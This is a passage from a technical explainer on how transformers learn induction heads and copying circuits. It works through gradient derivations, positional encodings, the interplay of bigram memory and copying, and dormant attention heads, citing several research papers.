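$$p_t^\top W_K^1\, p_{t-1} \approx c\;\, \mathbb{P}(t_q = t-1)\; \frac{1}{t}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{t}\Big), \qquad c = \frac{\eta\,\alpha\,\alpha'(T-1)}{T^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the strengths of the pairs in the output and matching memories. For the other positions that $t$ can attend to, the factor in brackets is $-1/t$ instead, so the previous position ranks first.

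The formula includes the probability because position $t$ helps only in sequences where it comes right after the trigger. The remaining factors come from the softmax in the first layer. When a position has a share $a$ of the attention, a small increase in its score raises that share in proportion to $a(1-a)$. Under uniform attention, $a = 1/t$, so at position 200 the head gives the previous token only 0.5% of its attention, and a small change in that token's score has very little effect.

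| Position $t$ | $\frac{1}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)$ | Weaker than at position 10 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 5.9 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 12 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 18 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 23 |

If the trigger is equally likely to appear first at any position, the link at position 200 is about 18 times weaker than the one at position 10. The previous token also needs a larger lead to get 99% of the attention, because there are 199 other positions instead of nine. The lead must be 9.9 at position 200, compared with 6.8 at position 10. Position 200 would therefore need a step about 29 times as large as position 10.

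In the experiments, a trigger's first appearance is much more likely to come early in the text than late. If a trigger makes up 1% of the text and characters are independent, it is about 7 times less likely to appear first at position 199 than at position 9. For a trigger that makes up 5%, the factor is about 17,000.

This is Bietti and colleagues' explanation for the faster learning of the first 64 positions. Triggers recur in their data, so a late position can also hold the right answer, but the model can usually copy it from the first occurrence. Once it does, the prediction error is small and the late positions get little gradient. Under the formula, late links would also grow more slowly even if the first occurrences of triggers were spread evenly across positions.

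A weak link can still be recalled correctly. In the formula, the previous position ranks first at every $t$, so the recall score would be perfect. The published version includes an error of order $1/N$ alongside the probability. For 65 characters this is 0.015, larger than the probability of 0.004 if all positions are equally likely. But this bound is on the combined error in all of a position's links. Under equal probabilities and with exactly orthogonal vectors, the error in any single link is at most about 1/65 of the signal.

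Imperfect orthogonality is a bigger problem. The strongest link, at position 2, is 0.25 on the table's scale. Position vectors in 128 dimensions typically overlap by 0.09, so this link adds an error of about 0.02 to the scores of other positions. From about position 45 onwards, the correct links are weaker than this error. By this rough estimate, a single step would lose many of the later pairs, and further training would have to recover them.

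### Absolute and relative positions

Wang and Sato (December 2024, revised September 2025) asked whether the weakness at late positions comes from how the model represents position. Their Theorem 1 restates the formula above for absolute positions, where each position has its own vector. They then derived the equivalent for relative positions, where each distance between tokens has its own vector.

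In the relative version, the query at position $t$ is just the token embedding $w_E(z_t)$. The key at position $s$ is $w_E(z_s) + r_{s-t}$, where $r_{-1}$ stands for one step back, $r_{-2}$ for two, and so on. The query contains no position, so the first layer has to link each token to the distance $-1$:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, r_{-1}^\top$$

According to their Theorem 2, one gradient step from zero stores these links. Leaving out small corrections, the strength for any token $v$ is

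$$w_E(v)^\top W_K^1\, r_{-1} \;\propto\; \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{P}(t_q = t-1)\; \frac{1}{t}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{t}\Big)$$

This is the expression for absolute positions, summed over all positions. With absolute positions, each term strengthens a separate link, so position 200 has only its own small term. When positions are relative, all the terms strengthen one link that the head uses wherever the token appears, so what the model learns from early positions also works at late ones.

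The relative model, however, needs a separate link for each token. A given character is the output token in only one sequence in 65, so its link gets 1/65 of the sum. The published formula omits this factor. If all first positions are equally likely, the link has strength 0.069 on the scale of the table. This is about the strength of an absolute link at position 13, and 14 times its strength at position 200.

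The recall scores of Wang and Sato's two trained models fit the theory. The absolute version lost most of its links beyond position 128, while the relative version kept over 90%. Both models had 256-dimensional vectors and no feed-forward layer, and were trained for 1,000 iterations with five random triggers.

A second experiment compared them more directly. It trained both versions on sequences of 128 characters and tested them on sequences of 256:

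| | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 | Previous-token score, first 128 | Previous-token score, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 83% | 79% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative positions | 87% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The absolute version's first layer stopped attending to the previous token after about position 100. It could not have learned the links beyond position 128, since no training sequence was that long. But its overall accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, probably because the second layer matches tokens, so a trigger at position 250 can still copy from an occurrence at position 20. Copying fails only if all the earlier occurrences are at positions where the first layer doesn't attend to the previous token.

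Wang and Sato say that a sequence in which a trigger first appears after position 128 is contrived. It would be for a common trigger, but if characters were independent, a character that makes up 1% of the text would be missing from the first 128 positions in about 28% of sequences.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) found a larger gap in models with only one layer. A head with relative positions stayed nearly perfect well beyond its training lengths, while the same head with learned absolute positions dropped to near chance at the first unseen length. Han and Chai derived this pattern in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) for a head that attends by position alone. With relative encodings, such a head can still look back a fixed distance, such as one step, in longer texts. Absolute encodings only let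 it keep attending to a fixed position, and neither kind handles a distance that grows with the text. The theory excludes tasks whose answer depends on the tokens, so it is relevant to looking one step back but not to the whole induction circuit.

### Links that depend on the token

In Wang and Sato's relative version, the first layer can't look one step back from a token that never appeared in training, because it has no link from that token to $r_{-1}$. The absolute version avoids this problem because its links don't involve tokens.

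For copying, this advantage is small. If "b" is new, the output memory has no pair for it either, and if "a" is new, the matching memory has none. Both memories store their pairs by token however the model represents position, so an unseen token would prevent copying either way. Strings of random symbols are different because only their order is new, and each symbol appeared in training.

Many language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that grow with position. The effect of position on an attention score then depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate faster than others, and the fastest are best at telling neighbouring positions apart. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that has a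 purely positional attention pattern and relies mostly on these fast rotations.

The same paper proves that an attention head can't produce such a pattern without a positional encoding. Wang and Sato get around this limit by adding a layer that works out the positions first. Their three-layer construction starts every text with a special marker token:

1. The first layer recovers each token's position. A head that averages over $t$ tokens picks up $1/t$ of the marker, and a feed-forward layer can convert this into $t$.
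2. The second layer scores each position $i$ as $C \cdot i$, where $C$ is a large constant, so the latest visible position gets nearly all the attention. Each token may attend only to those before it, which makes the previous token the latest one visible.
3. The third layer matches the current token and copies the answer, as the second layer does in the original circuit.

If a token could attend to itself, the second layer would pick the current token instead of the previous one. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

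## Why global token pairs are learned before copying

The derivation of the three copying memories left out the fourth trained matrix, the global bigram memory $W_F$. It assumed that $W_F$ had already learned which characters usually follow which, so that most remaining errors came after triggers. When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together, the model did learn ordinary character pairs before copying.

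### A table of log probabilities

*Birth of a Transformer* gives a formula for the matrix that would predict ordinary characters perfectly:

$$W_F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$$

Here $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ is the probability that character $j$ follows character $i$ in the Shakespeare data. If the current character is $i$, only the terms containing $w_E(i)$ contribute, and the logit of each $j$ is $\ln \pi_b(j \mid i)$. Exponentiating these logits gives probabilities that already sum to 1, so the softmax returns $\pi_b(j \mid i)$.

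The copying memories store one partner for each input, whereas $W_F$ stores a weight for each of the 4,225 ordered pairs of characters. In 128 dimensions, 65 random vectors are linearly independent, so some matrix produces all 4,225 logits exactly, even though the vectors are not quite orthogonal.

Many pairs never occur in the plays, and matching their zero probability exactly would require logits of minus infinity. A trained matrix can only approximate this, but moderate values are enough. For example, if two characters each follow "x" half the time and the other 63 have logits 10 lower, those 63 get a combined probability of about 0.14%.

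Gradient descent can find the table because the first lemma applies directly to $W_F$ and the loss is convex in this matrix. The first step from zero gives each pair a weight proportional to $\pi_b(j \mid i) - 1/N$. These weights aren't logarithms, but they already rank the successors of every character correctly, so later steps only have to adjust their sizes.

### Training all four matrices together

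For the joint run, Bietti and colleagues used three random triggers per sequence, drew the output tokens uniformly and set the learning rate to 1. The loss covered every prediction, and they tracked two parts of it separately. The global loss is measured on characters that follow non-triggers, and the in-context loss on the output tokens that the model can copy.

The global loss and the KL divergence of $W_F$ both fell quickly in the first iterations. The output memory's recall score also rose early, but copying improved only slightly, as the derivation predicts. Full copying took longer, and the researchers think the key-query matrices caused the delay. The model also learned ordinary pairs first in their runs with fixed triggers.

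So the model starts learning the copying circuit before it finishes learning the global token pairs. The output memory begins to learn at about the same time as $W_F$, but the pairs it stores help little until the two attention heads can find the right token.

### Why the table learns faster

The current character enters $W_F$ at full strength, while the output memory receives a blend of the whole context. For equally common characters with one correct partner each, the first gradient step gives a correct pair a strength of about $\eta/N$ in $W_F$ and about $\eta/(NT)$ in the output memory. With $N = 65$ characters and $T = 256$ positions, these are about $\eta/65$ and $\eta/16{,}640$, so the pair is about 256 times stronger in $W_F$.

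The factor is only a rough guide to the joint run, because its figure for the output memory relies on two assumptions that don't hold there. It assumes that every prediction in the loss is a copy, which overestimates how fast the memory is learned, and that the output token has appeared only once, which underestimates it. Suppose three triggers each make up 5% of the text. Then about 15% of the predictions are copies, and each output token takes up an extra 5% of the context. The output memory's first step is therefore weaker than $W_F$'s by a factor of $1/(0.15 \times 0.05)$, or about 130.

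Dilution also weakens the effect of what the output memory has already stored. $W_F$ applies its pairs to an undiluted embedding at every prediction, while the output memory, until attention sharpens, applies its pairs to a blend in which the right character's surplus is again only 5%. In the same example, this reduces the effect on the right logit by another factor of 20, for a combined factor of about 2,700.

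The matching memory is even weaker after its first step, at about $\eta^2$ divided by 55 billion in the earlier example. The first step of the previous-token memory is proportional to $\eta^4$, because it includes the strengths of both other memories as factors. These are strengths after a single step from zero, while the real matrices started at random values and took many steps, so the ratios don't translate directly into training times.

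The table also gets more training examples, since every ordinary character provides one. Once $W_F$ predicts these characters well, their errors average out to roughly zero and they stop contributing to the gradient. The remaining gradient comes mostly from the tokens after triggers. According to the appendix of *Birth of a Transformer*, joint training reaches the derivation's simplified setting in this way, with only copying left to learn.

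The last reason for the delay is that copying requires three matrices to work together. As a toy example, suppose three strengths start at 0.1 and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. All three reach 0.2 after 5 units of time, 0.5 after 8 and 1 after 9. Their product, which represents the strength of the whole circuit, is 0.008, 0.125 and 1 at those times. This product stays below 1% of its final value for more than half the time and gains most of that value in the last ninth. The real circuit is less symmetrical, since the output memory can learn without the other two.

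*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction circuit into five computations, such as attending to the previous token, copying it and matching it, and groups these into three subcircuits. It attributes the sudden drop in loss to interactions between the subcircuits.

Noise adds to the difference when the data are limited. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, changed the copying task so that the trigger is followed by its usual output half the time and by an extra token, the same one in every sequence, the other half. This gives the model a global pair and a copying rule for the same trigger. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the extra token in very few steps and developed the induction head more slowly.

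They then analysed one gradient step in a model with a single attention layer and a linear feed-forward matrix. With equal learning rates, the feed-forward matrix raises the fixed token above its competitors by about $\eta/2$, and the attention layer's value matrix by only about $\eta/(2N)$. The feed-forward matrix needs few sequences to do this reliably, while the value matrix needs on the order of $N$. The model could store the global pair in either matrix, and the theorem explains why the pair ends up in the feed-forward one. It doesn't cover how long the copying circuit takes to form.

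Chen and colleagues saw a similar order in Pythia-1B, a language model trained on web text. They gave it sentences that ended in "to", where the correct next word was a name from earlier in the sentence. From about training step 10 to step 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the". It preferred the correct name only after step 2,000. This task requires more than an induction head, so the delay may have additional causes.

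### A theorem with four phases

None of this calculates how long the delay lasts. Wang and colleagues did so in October 2024 (revised in 2025) for a much smaller model, whose tokens are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has to output two numbers:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, x_{L-2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+\alpha} \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} a_s\, x_s, \quad a_s \propto \exp\big(w^2\, x_L\, x_{s-1}\big)$$

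The first is a scaled copy of the token two places back, which they call the 4-gram part because it depends on the last three tokens. The second is the smoothed version of copying from their approximation theorem. Four quantities determine the difficulty:

- $\alpha$ is the weight of the 4-gram part relative to the copying part.
- $L$ is the length of the sequence.
- $w$ sets how strongly the target favours tokens whose predecessor matches the current token.
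- $\sigma$ is the small value at which all the trained parameters start.

The model's first layer has one head, which attends by distance. The second layer has one head that attends by distance and another that matches tokens. Wang and colleagues trained the first layer alone until it attended only to the previous token, then froze it and trained the second layer. They proved that this second stage has four phases:

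| Phase | 4-gram part | Copying part |
|---|---|---|
| Partial learning | Loss falls to 1% of its initial value or less, in a time that doesn't grow with $L$ | At least 99% of the initial loss remains |
| Plateau | Already mostly learned | Loss barely changes, while the matching weight grows exponentially from $\sigma$ |
| Emergence | Already mostly learned | Loss falls to 1% of its plateau level |
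| Convergence | Loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ | Loss shrinks exponentially |

Up to a constant factor, the plateau lasts for

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\, L\, \ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

The plotted run used $\alpha = 1$, $L = 40$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $w = 0.49$. The expression then equals $4 \times 40 \times 4.6 / 0.24$, or about 3,070 units of time. At the run's learning rate of 0.1, each unit is ten iterations, so the plateau would last roughly 31,000 of the 100,000 iterations. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the constant is unknown. The formula is more useful for comparisons. Doubling the sequence length doubles the length of the plateau, and so does reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001.

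The logarithm comes from the matching head, whose attention scores contain the product of a key weight and a query weight. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so when both start at 0.01, they grow slowly at first. The position head's scores depend on a single parameter, so its growth isn't slowed in this way. Bietti and colleagues' simplified model lacks this cause of delay because they fixed the query matrices at the identity.

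The factor $(1+\alpha)^2 L$ arises because the copying part makes up so little of the loss. Its target is an average of nearly $L$ independent numbers, so it is usually close to zero, and a model that outputs zero is only slightly wrong. With the plotted values, the copying part contributes about 0.004 to the initial loss and the 4-gram part 0.125.

In the proof, the output side also learns first within the copying part. The value weight reaches its target in time proportional to $L$, while the matching weight is still close to its starting value.

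Muşat and colleagues found that the time until an induction head emerges in their model grows with the square of the context length, whereas Wang and colleagues' plateau grows only linearly. The difference probably arises because Wang and colleagues' pre-trained first layer supplies a full copy of the previous token, while Muşat and colleagues' model starts with only a faint trace of it.

### How far the theorem applies

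In the 4-gram part, the model just copies $x_{L-2}$ from the context, whereas an ordinary 4-gram model stores how often each token follows each sequence of three. Wang and colleagues chose $x_{L-2}$ as the target because their first layer already makes the current and previous tokens available, so copying either of those would be trivial. The theorem therefore compares retrieving a token by its distance with retrieving one by its content. The model has no feed-forward layer and nothing like the table in $W_F$, so the theorem supports the explanation of Bietti and colleagues' run only by analogy.

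The theorem also assumes that the first layer has already been trained and its previous-token memory is complete, so we can't use it to determine how much of the delay in learning to copy comes from learning that memory.

The copying in the theorem also concentrates attention only slightly. At $w = 0.49$, if the current token is 1, a position preceded by a 1 gets only 1.27 times the weight of one preceded by a 0, whereas an induction head has to put nearly all its attention on one position. For the copying part, the proof replaces the softmax with exponentials divided by a fixed number, which is accurate only while the scores are small.

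Wang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in less artificial conditions. They trained a standard two-layer transformer with two heads per layer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, updating both layers at once. The loss again had a clear plateau. The position parameters grew first, and the key and query matrices grew slowly and then roughly exponentially as the loss left the plateau. This supports the claim that the model learns matching more slowly than position. But they measured only the overall size of the parameters, which can't show that an induction head caused the drop in loss.

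In another test, the small model's tokens had 100 dimensions. Plain gradient descent learned the 4-gram part and then stayed on the plateau for the rest of the run. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, got past it, though it went through several plateaus on the way. The length of the delay thus depends on the optimizer as well as the task.

### Which data slow down copying

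Bietti and colleagues varied the triggers and found three choices that can slow down copying. They compared the recall scores of the individual matrices to work out which one was behind each delay:

| Choice | Effect on the data | Memory they suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers per sequence | Fewer output tokens to learn from | Output memory |
| Only rare fixed triggers | Fewer output tokens to learn from | Output memory |
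| Random instead of fixed triggers | More triggers to store, so more data needed | Key-query matrices |

These hypotheses are based on the recall curves and weren't tested separately. The "rare" triggers were still the sixth to tenth most common characters in the plays.

The rough estimate for the output memory's first step fits the first two rows. If $K$ triggers each make up a fraction $f$ of the text, then a fraction $Kf$ of the predictions are copies, and each output token has a surplus of $f$ in the context. The signal is proportional to the product, $Kf^2$, so halving $K$ halves the signal, while halving $f$ reduces it to a quarter.

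Kawata and colleagues proved that more triggers make an induction head harder to learn. This doesn't contradict the first row, because Bietti and colleagues' $K$ is the number of triggers in a single sequence, and a higher $K$ means more chances to copy. Kawata and colleagues always use one trigger per sequence and vary how many different tokens can be the trigger. Their result therefore corresponds to the third row, the switch from fixed to random triggers.

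Natural text has no designated triggers, but Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs strongly affect whether induction heads form.

### Why varied outputs help

The choice of output tokens affects what the model learns to copy. Bietti and colleagues trained one model on uniformly drawn outputs and another on outputs drawn from the Shakespeare statistics, where the trigger "t" often had the output "h". The model trained on uniform outputs copied well when tested on either kind of data. The model trained on Shakespeare outputs was less accurate when tested on uniform ones.

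One explanation in *Birth of a Transformer* is that $W_F$ already predicts many of the Shakespeare-like outputs, which leaves less error for the copying circuit to learn from. When outputs are uniform, a perfect table of Shakespeare character pairs gives the right answer an average probability of 1/65 for any trigger, because the trigger's 65 probabilities add up to 1. When outputs follow the Shakespeare frequencies, the average can be much higher. For example, it is 27.5% for a trigger that one character follows half the time and ten others follow 5% of the time each.

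In that example, the average error on the right answer falls from about 98% to 73%, which would slow down learning but not stop it. For a trigger like "q", which is nearly always followed by "u", almost no error would be left.

The second explanation is the variety of output tokens. A character that rarely follows any trigger is rarely an output token, so the output memory gets few examples of it, and copying it later is likely to fail. Uniform outputs give every character the same number of examples. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Both fit the earlier observation that the previous-token memory learned roughly equally well on either kind of data.

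### Why varied distances help

Kawata and colleagues' model learns to match triggers only if the distances between them vary enough. They checked which mistakes it makes when the two gaps in a test sequence differ. Often it outputs the token at the position where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal. In other cases, it picks the answer position that goes with the shortest gap in the training data, wherever the second trigger is. Both mistakes became less common as the researchers widened the range of gaps.

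More varied gaps require longer sequences, and the computation in attention grows with the square of the sequence length. The criterion for favouring matching was that the ratio $R$, which measures how strongly a single gap length dominates, should be at most one over the number of possible triggers. The distribution that meets this criterion with the least computation uses only gaps from 1 up to the number of triggers, with probabilities proportional to the gap length.

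With four possible triggers, for example, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens should have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A uniform distribution starting at 1 would have to include every gap up to 31 to meet the same criterion. This would raise the average squared gap, which Kawata and colleagues aim to minimize, from 10 to 336. Short gaps cause most of the problem because their position links get a disproportionately strong gradient, so making them rare is far more efficient than adding many long ones. The theorem determines the threshold for $R$ only up to a constant, and Kawata and colleagues note that the best distribution could change if the objective also included the number of training sequences needed.

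## How stored pairs and copied tokens share the prediction

Once joint training has produced both a global bigram memory and a copying circuit, the model has two sources for its next prediction, and they can disagree. After "t", for example, the bigram memory favours "h", but the copying circuit favours "Q" if "Q" followed "t" earlier in the sequence. The residual stream adds the two outputs, and the model predicts the character with the highest total logit. The hand-built construction does not specify how strong each contribution should be.

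When the triggers are fixed, *Birth of a Transformer* suggests leaving them out of the sum for $W_F$, so that only the copying circuit affects the prediction after a trigger. With random triggers, no character is always a trigger, so the sum must include every character.

Bietti and colleagues found that the trained model's predictions often followed the induction head, except when the copied token was already one of the bigram memory's top predictions. In those cases, the predictions tended to follow the bigram memory.

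### When copying is the better guess

This behaviour is close to what the data call for. Suppose "a" has probability $p$ of being a trigger, and "b" has followed it all $n$ times it has appeared so far. If "a" is a trigger, the generator had a chance of $1/N$ of drawing "b" as its output. If "a" is an ordinary character, "b" had to come up $n$ times in a row, each time with probability $\pi = \pi_b(b \mid a)$. Bayes' rule then gives

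$$P(\text{a is a trigger}) = \frac{p/N}{p/N + (1-p)\,\pi^n}$$

For 65 characters and $p = 20\%$, the ideal predictions are as follows. The last column shows how much the copying circuit would have to raise the logit of "b" if the table already supplies the log probability of "b".

| Global probability of "b" after "a" | Times "b" has followed "a" | Chance that "a" is a trigger | Ideal probability of "b" | Boost needed |
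|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 79% | 79% | 8.3 |
| 2% | 1 | 16% | 18% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.3% | 31% | 0.04 |
| 30% | 5 | 61% | 73% | 1.8 |

An unusual character after "a" is strong evidence that "a" is a trigger, while a common one is hardly any evidence. If two different characters have followed "a", it can't be a trigger, so the ideal boost is zero. A copying circuit with one fixed strength can't give the right boost in all of these cases.

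### A formula for the sum

Wang and Sato first analyzed the hand-built memories at a fixed strength of 1 and found that copying has almost no influence. In a text of 256 tokens, the second layer's attention is spread so thinly that a token seen once after the trigger gains less than 0.01 in its logit. By comparison, a global probability of 10% contributes $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3.

At this strength, the position of a pair also matters. Suppose two different tokens have each followed the trigger once. The later token benefits from having traces of both earlier triggers at its position, but first-layer attention is spread more thinly further into the text. If the first token is at position 100, the second gets the higher copying score only if it comes within the next 37 positions.

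Position stops mattering when both key-query matrices are strong enough for sharp attention. The second layer then divides its attention equally among all earlier matches. Let $f(v)$ be the number of times that $v$ has followed the current token $a$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the output memory. Leaving out the correction for sequences that begin with $a$, Wang and Sato's Proposition 3 gives the logit of $v$ as

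$$\xi_v \approx \ln \pi_b(v \mid a) + \lambda\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}$$

The logit is the log of the global probability plus $\lambda$ times the share of earlier occurrences that $v$ followed.

Suppose one token has a global probability of 0.01 and has followed the trigger every time in this text, while a second token has a global probability of 0.5 but has never followed the trigger here. The first token is more likely if $\ln 0.01 + \lambda > \ln 0.5$, so the strength $\lambda$ must exceed $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. At exactly that strength, the two tokens each have a probability of about 34%. The first token reaches 99% when $\lambda$ is about 9.2. If it has followed the trigger only half the time, and a third token has followed it the other half, $\lambda$ must be about 7.8 for the first token to match the second.

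For pairs that never occur in the training data, Wang and Sato replace the zero probability with a small number $\epsilon$, so that the model can still copy them. The $\lambda$ needed to copy an unseen pair depends on $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the pair needs a $\lambda$ of 13.1 to beat the rival when the rival's probability is 0.5.

Wang and Sato remark that global knowledge in this model only suppresses tokens, since log probabilities are never positive. This is partly a matter of convention. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so lowering the logits of all tokens but one has the same effect as raising that token's logit by the same amount.

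More importantly, the formula uses shares and ignores counts. One occurrence out of one gives the same boost as ten out of ten, although ten are much better evidence that the character is a trigger.

### Why both scores slip late in training

The formula may also explain why the global bigram memory fits the Shakespeare statistics slightly less well towards the end of joint training. With random triggers, the induction head also copies after ordinary characters. Suppose "h" follows "t" 30% of the time, and 35 other characters follow it 2% of the time each. In a long text, the characters after earlier occurrences of "t" will have roughly the same shares. With $\lambda = 8$, the copying circuit adds 2.4 to the logit of "h" and 0.16 to each of the others. If $W_F$ still held the exact log probabilities, the model would give "h" a probability of 80% instead of 30%.

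The model has counted the same statistics twice. $W_F$ can correct for this by lowering its score for "h", which improves the full model's predictions but makes $W_F$ perform worse when tested alone.

This doesn't explain the decline in the output memory's recall score, which depends only on the ranking of partners. The likely reason is the order of the layers. $W_F$ comes after the second attention head, so its input includes whatever the output memory has written. A copied token therefore affects the logits through the combination

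$$(I + W_F)\, W_O^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The recall score tests $W_O^2$ alone, but training only needs the combination to give good predictions. Part of the copying can move into $W_F$.

Bietti and colleagues similarly suggest that $W_F$ starts to use the induction head's signal to distinguish triggers from ordinary characters, which would help in this run because its triggers were random. But a linear $W_F$ responds to the current character and the copied one separately and adds the results, so it can only partly match the ideal boost, which depends on how likely the two are to occur together. A nonlinear feed-forward layer could respond to the combination.

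### A test with conflicting countries

Wang and Sato tested their formula on a transformer trained on lists of capitals and countries, such as "Tokyo Japan". They also paired each capital with ten false countries, so that the real one was likely but not certain. Each training sequence had five trigger words with randomly drawn outputs, which made copying useful. The model used relative positions and had 512 dimensions and about 2 million parameters.

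In each test prompt, they repeated a capital with one wrong word, $B_1$, then with another, $B_2$, and ended with the capital alone. The model had not learned either pair in training. Over 1,000 such prompts, they varied how often each pair appeared and recorded whether the model predicted $B_1$, $B_2$ or a word from its global knowledge.

As $B_1$ became more frequent, the model predicted it more often, and the majority switched from one word to the other when the counts were about equal. The formula predicts both results. It can also explain why answers from global knowledge were more common at equal counts, where each wrong word gets a boost of only $\lambda/2$. That may be too little to outscore the real country, even if a boost of $\lambda$ would be enough.

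Global answers also became more common when nearly all the pairs in the prompt were the same. This last result fits the formula less well, because a word with nearly all the occurrences gets nearly the full boost, which would suggest fewer global answers. Wang and Sato's explanation is that the stored score of $B_1$ may be so low that $B_1$ loses to the real country even with the full boost, while $B_2$ would win with the same boost. The answer would then change from $B_2$ to the real country as $B_1$ replaces $B_2$ in the prompt.

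This would require the trained model to give two unlearned pairs quite different scores, whereas the construction gives both $\epsilon$. For the change to come only when $B_2$ has almost disappeared, $B_2$ would also have to score higher than the real country with very little contribution from the context. That seems unlikely for a pair the model never learned, so something outside the formula is probably involved.

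### Removing the feed-forward layer

If the two sources are in different parts of the network, removing one should leave the other intact. Chen and colleagues tested this on their noisy version of the copying task, where a fixed extra token replaces the trigger's usual output half the time. The full two-layer model gave the extra token a probability of about 50%, matching the training data. Without its second feed-forward layer, it gave the usual output a probability of about 98%.

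The second-layer head had also learned to skip the extra token, attending to positions after a trigger only when they held the usual output. A model trained without the extra token attended to every position after a trigger, but it became selective after further training on the noisy data.

Their second theorem derives this preference in a simplified one-layer model with unlimited data. Once the feed-forward matrix predicts the extra token, one step on the key-query matrix favours positions after the trigger over other positions by at least order $1/N^3$. Among these, it favours the usual output over the extra token by at least order $1/N^4$. The second preference is much weaker, but further training can strengthen it.

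So in this task, the two parts divide the work during training, which avoids much of the conflict. This is easier than with random triggers and Shakespeare statistics, where any character can be either a copied output or an ordinary successor. Here the extra token is the same in every sequence, so the head only has to learn to avoid one token.

The two kinds of association can also be separated within a single matrix. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with no feed-forward layers, the value matrix stored both. Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products of orthogonal directions, ordered by strength, and the extra token's association was in the weakest direction. For a case with two ordinary outputs, they proved that the probability the model gives the extra token after this direction is removed shrinks towards zero as training continues.

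They then applied the same kind of truncation to the feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B, using a method that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. At training step 14,000, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of "the":

| Prompt | Right answer relative to "the", full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences ending in "to", where the answer is a name from the context | 2.3 times | 12.3 times |
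| "Madrid is located in" | 0.16 times | 11.3 times |

The prompt in the first row is closer to a copying task, because it contains the name. "Spain" doesn't appear in the second prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights. Truncation therefore seems to weaken generic continuations such as "in the" without removing all stored knowledge.

Truncation had mixed effects on grade-school maths problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the standard eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%. These drops suggest that the removed directions also held some helpful associations.

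### What a head does with nothing to copy

Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. If it always copied something, it would disturb the bigram memory's predictions after every ordinary character. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found one way training solves this problem.

Guo and colleagues used the Shakespeare statistics with "t", "e" and the space as fixed triggers. The character after a trigger is always a copy of the one before it, so a single attention layer is enough. Every sequence begins with a special start token. In the trained model, the head attended to the preceding character whenever the current one was a trigger. On all other characters, it put most of its attention on the start token, whose value vector was close to zero. The head then added almost nothing to the residual stream, and the feed-forward layer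 made the prediction alone. Guo and colleagues call the head active on triggers and dormant on other characters.

To check this, they disabled each part in turn. Without the head, predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before, but copying was worse than random guessing. Without the feed-forward layer, the model still copied much better than chance, but its predictions after ordinary characters became nearly random.

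Guo and colleagues' analysis starts after the feed-forward layer has learned the character pairs. Any attention to ordinary tokens then makes the prediction worse, so training raises the start token's score. When the start token's value vector is small and constant, the score grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ with training time $t$, and the attention left on other tokens shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. A high score drives the value vector towards the same small number in every coordinate, which raises all logits equally and has no effect on the prediction. The growing score and the change in the value vector therefore reinforce each other. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function whose weights needn't add up to 1, the model learned the task without attention building up on the start token.

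An induction head could use a start token in the same way when the current character has not appeared before. Suppose the start token scores 8, a match scores 12, and every other position in a 256-token text scores 0. The start token gets 92% of the attention when there is no match, while a single match gets 98%. But this doesn't help when an ordinary character repeats, because that also produces a match. Guo and colleagues' triggers are fixed, so the current character alone determines whether the head should be active.

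In language models, a head can be dormant on one kind of text and active on another. Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that was dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. Disabling it greatly increased the loss on code but barely changed it on Wikipedia. They also followed the training of another model, OLMo-7B, which has no special start token. In the layer they examined, the first token and the full stop filled that role instead, and together they soon received more than 90% of the attention on a short test sentence.

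## Whether the same order appears in joint training and other models

Bietti and colleagues' three-step derivation trains the output memory first, then the matching memory, then the previous-token memory. The researchers chose this order and used staged training, in which one part of a network learns while the rest stays fixed. Such a proof shows that training in a given order is enough to build the circuit, but not that a network would follow that order if all its parts trained at once. Other proofs build the same circuit by training the first layer before the second.

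Joint training is a better test of the order because every part can learn from the start. Muşat and colleagues (November 2025) proved the most complete theorem about joint training.

### A task with nothing to memorize

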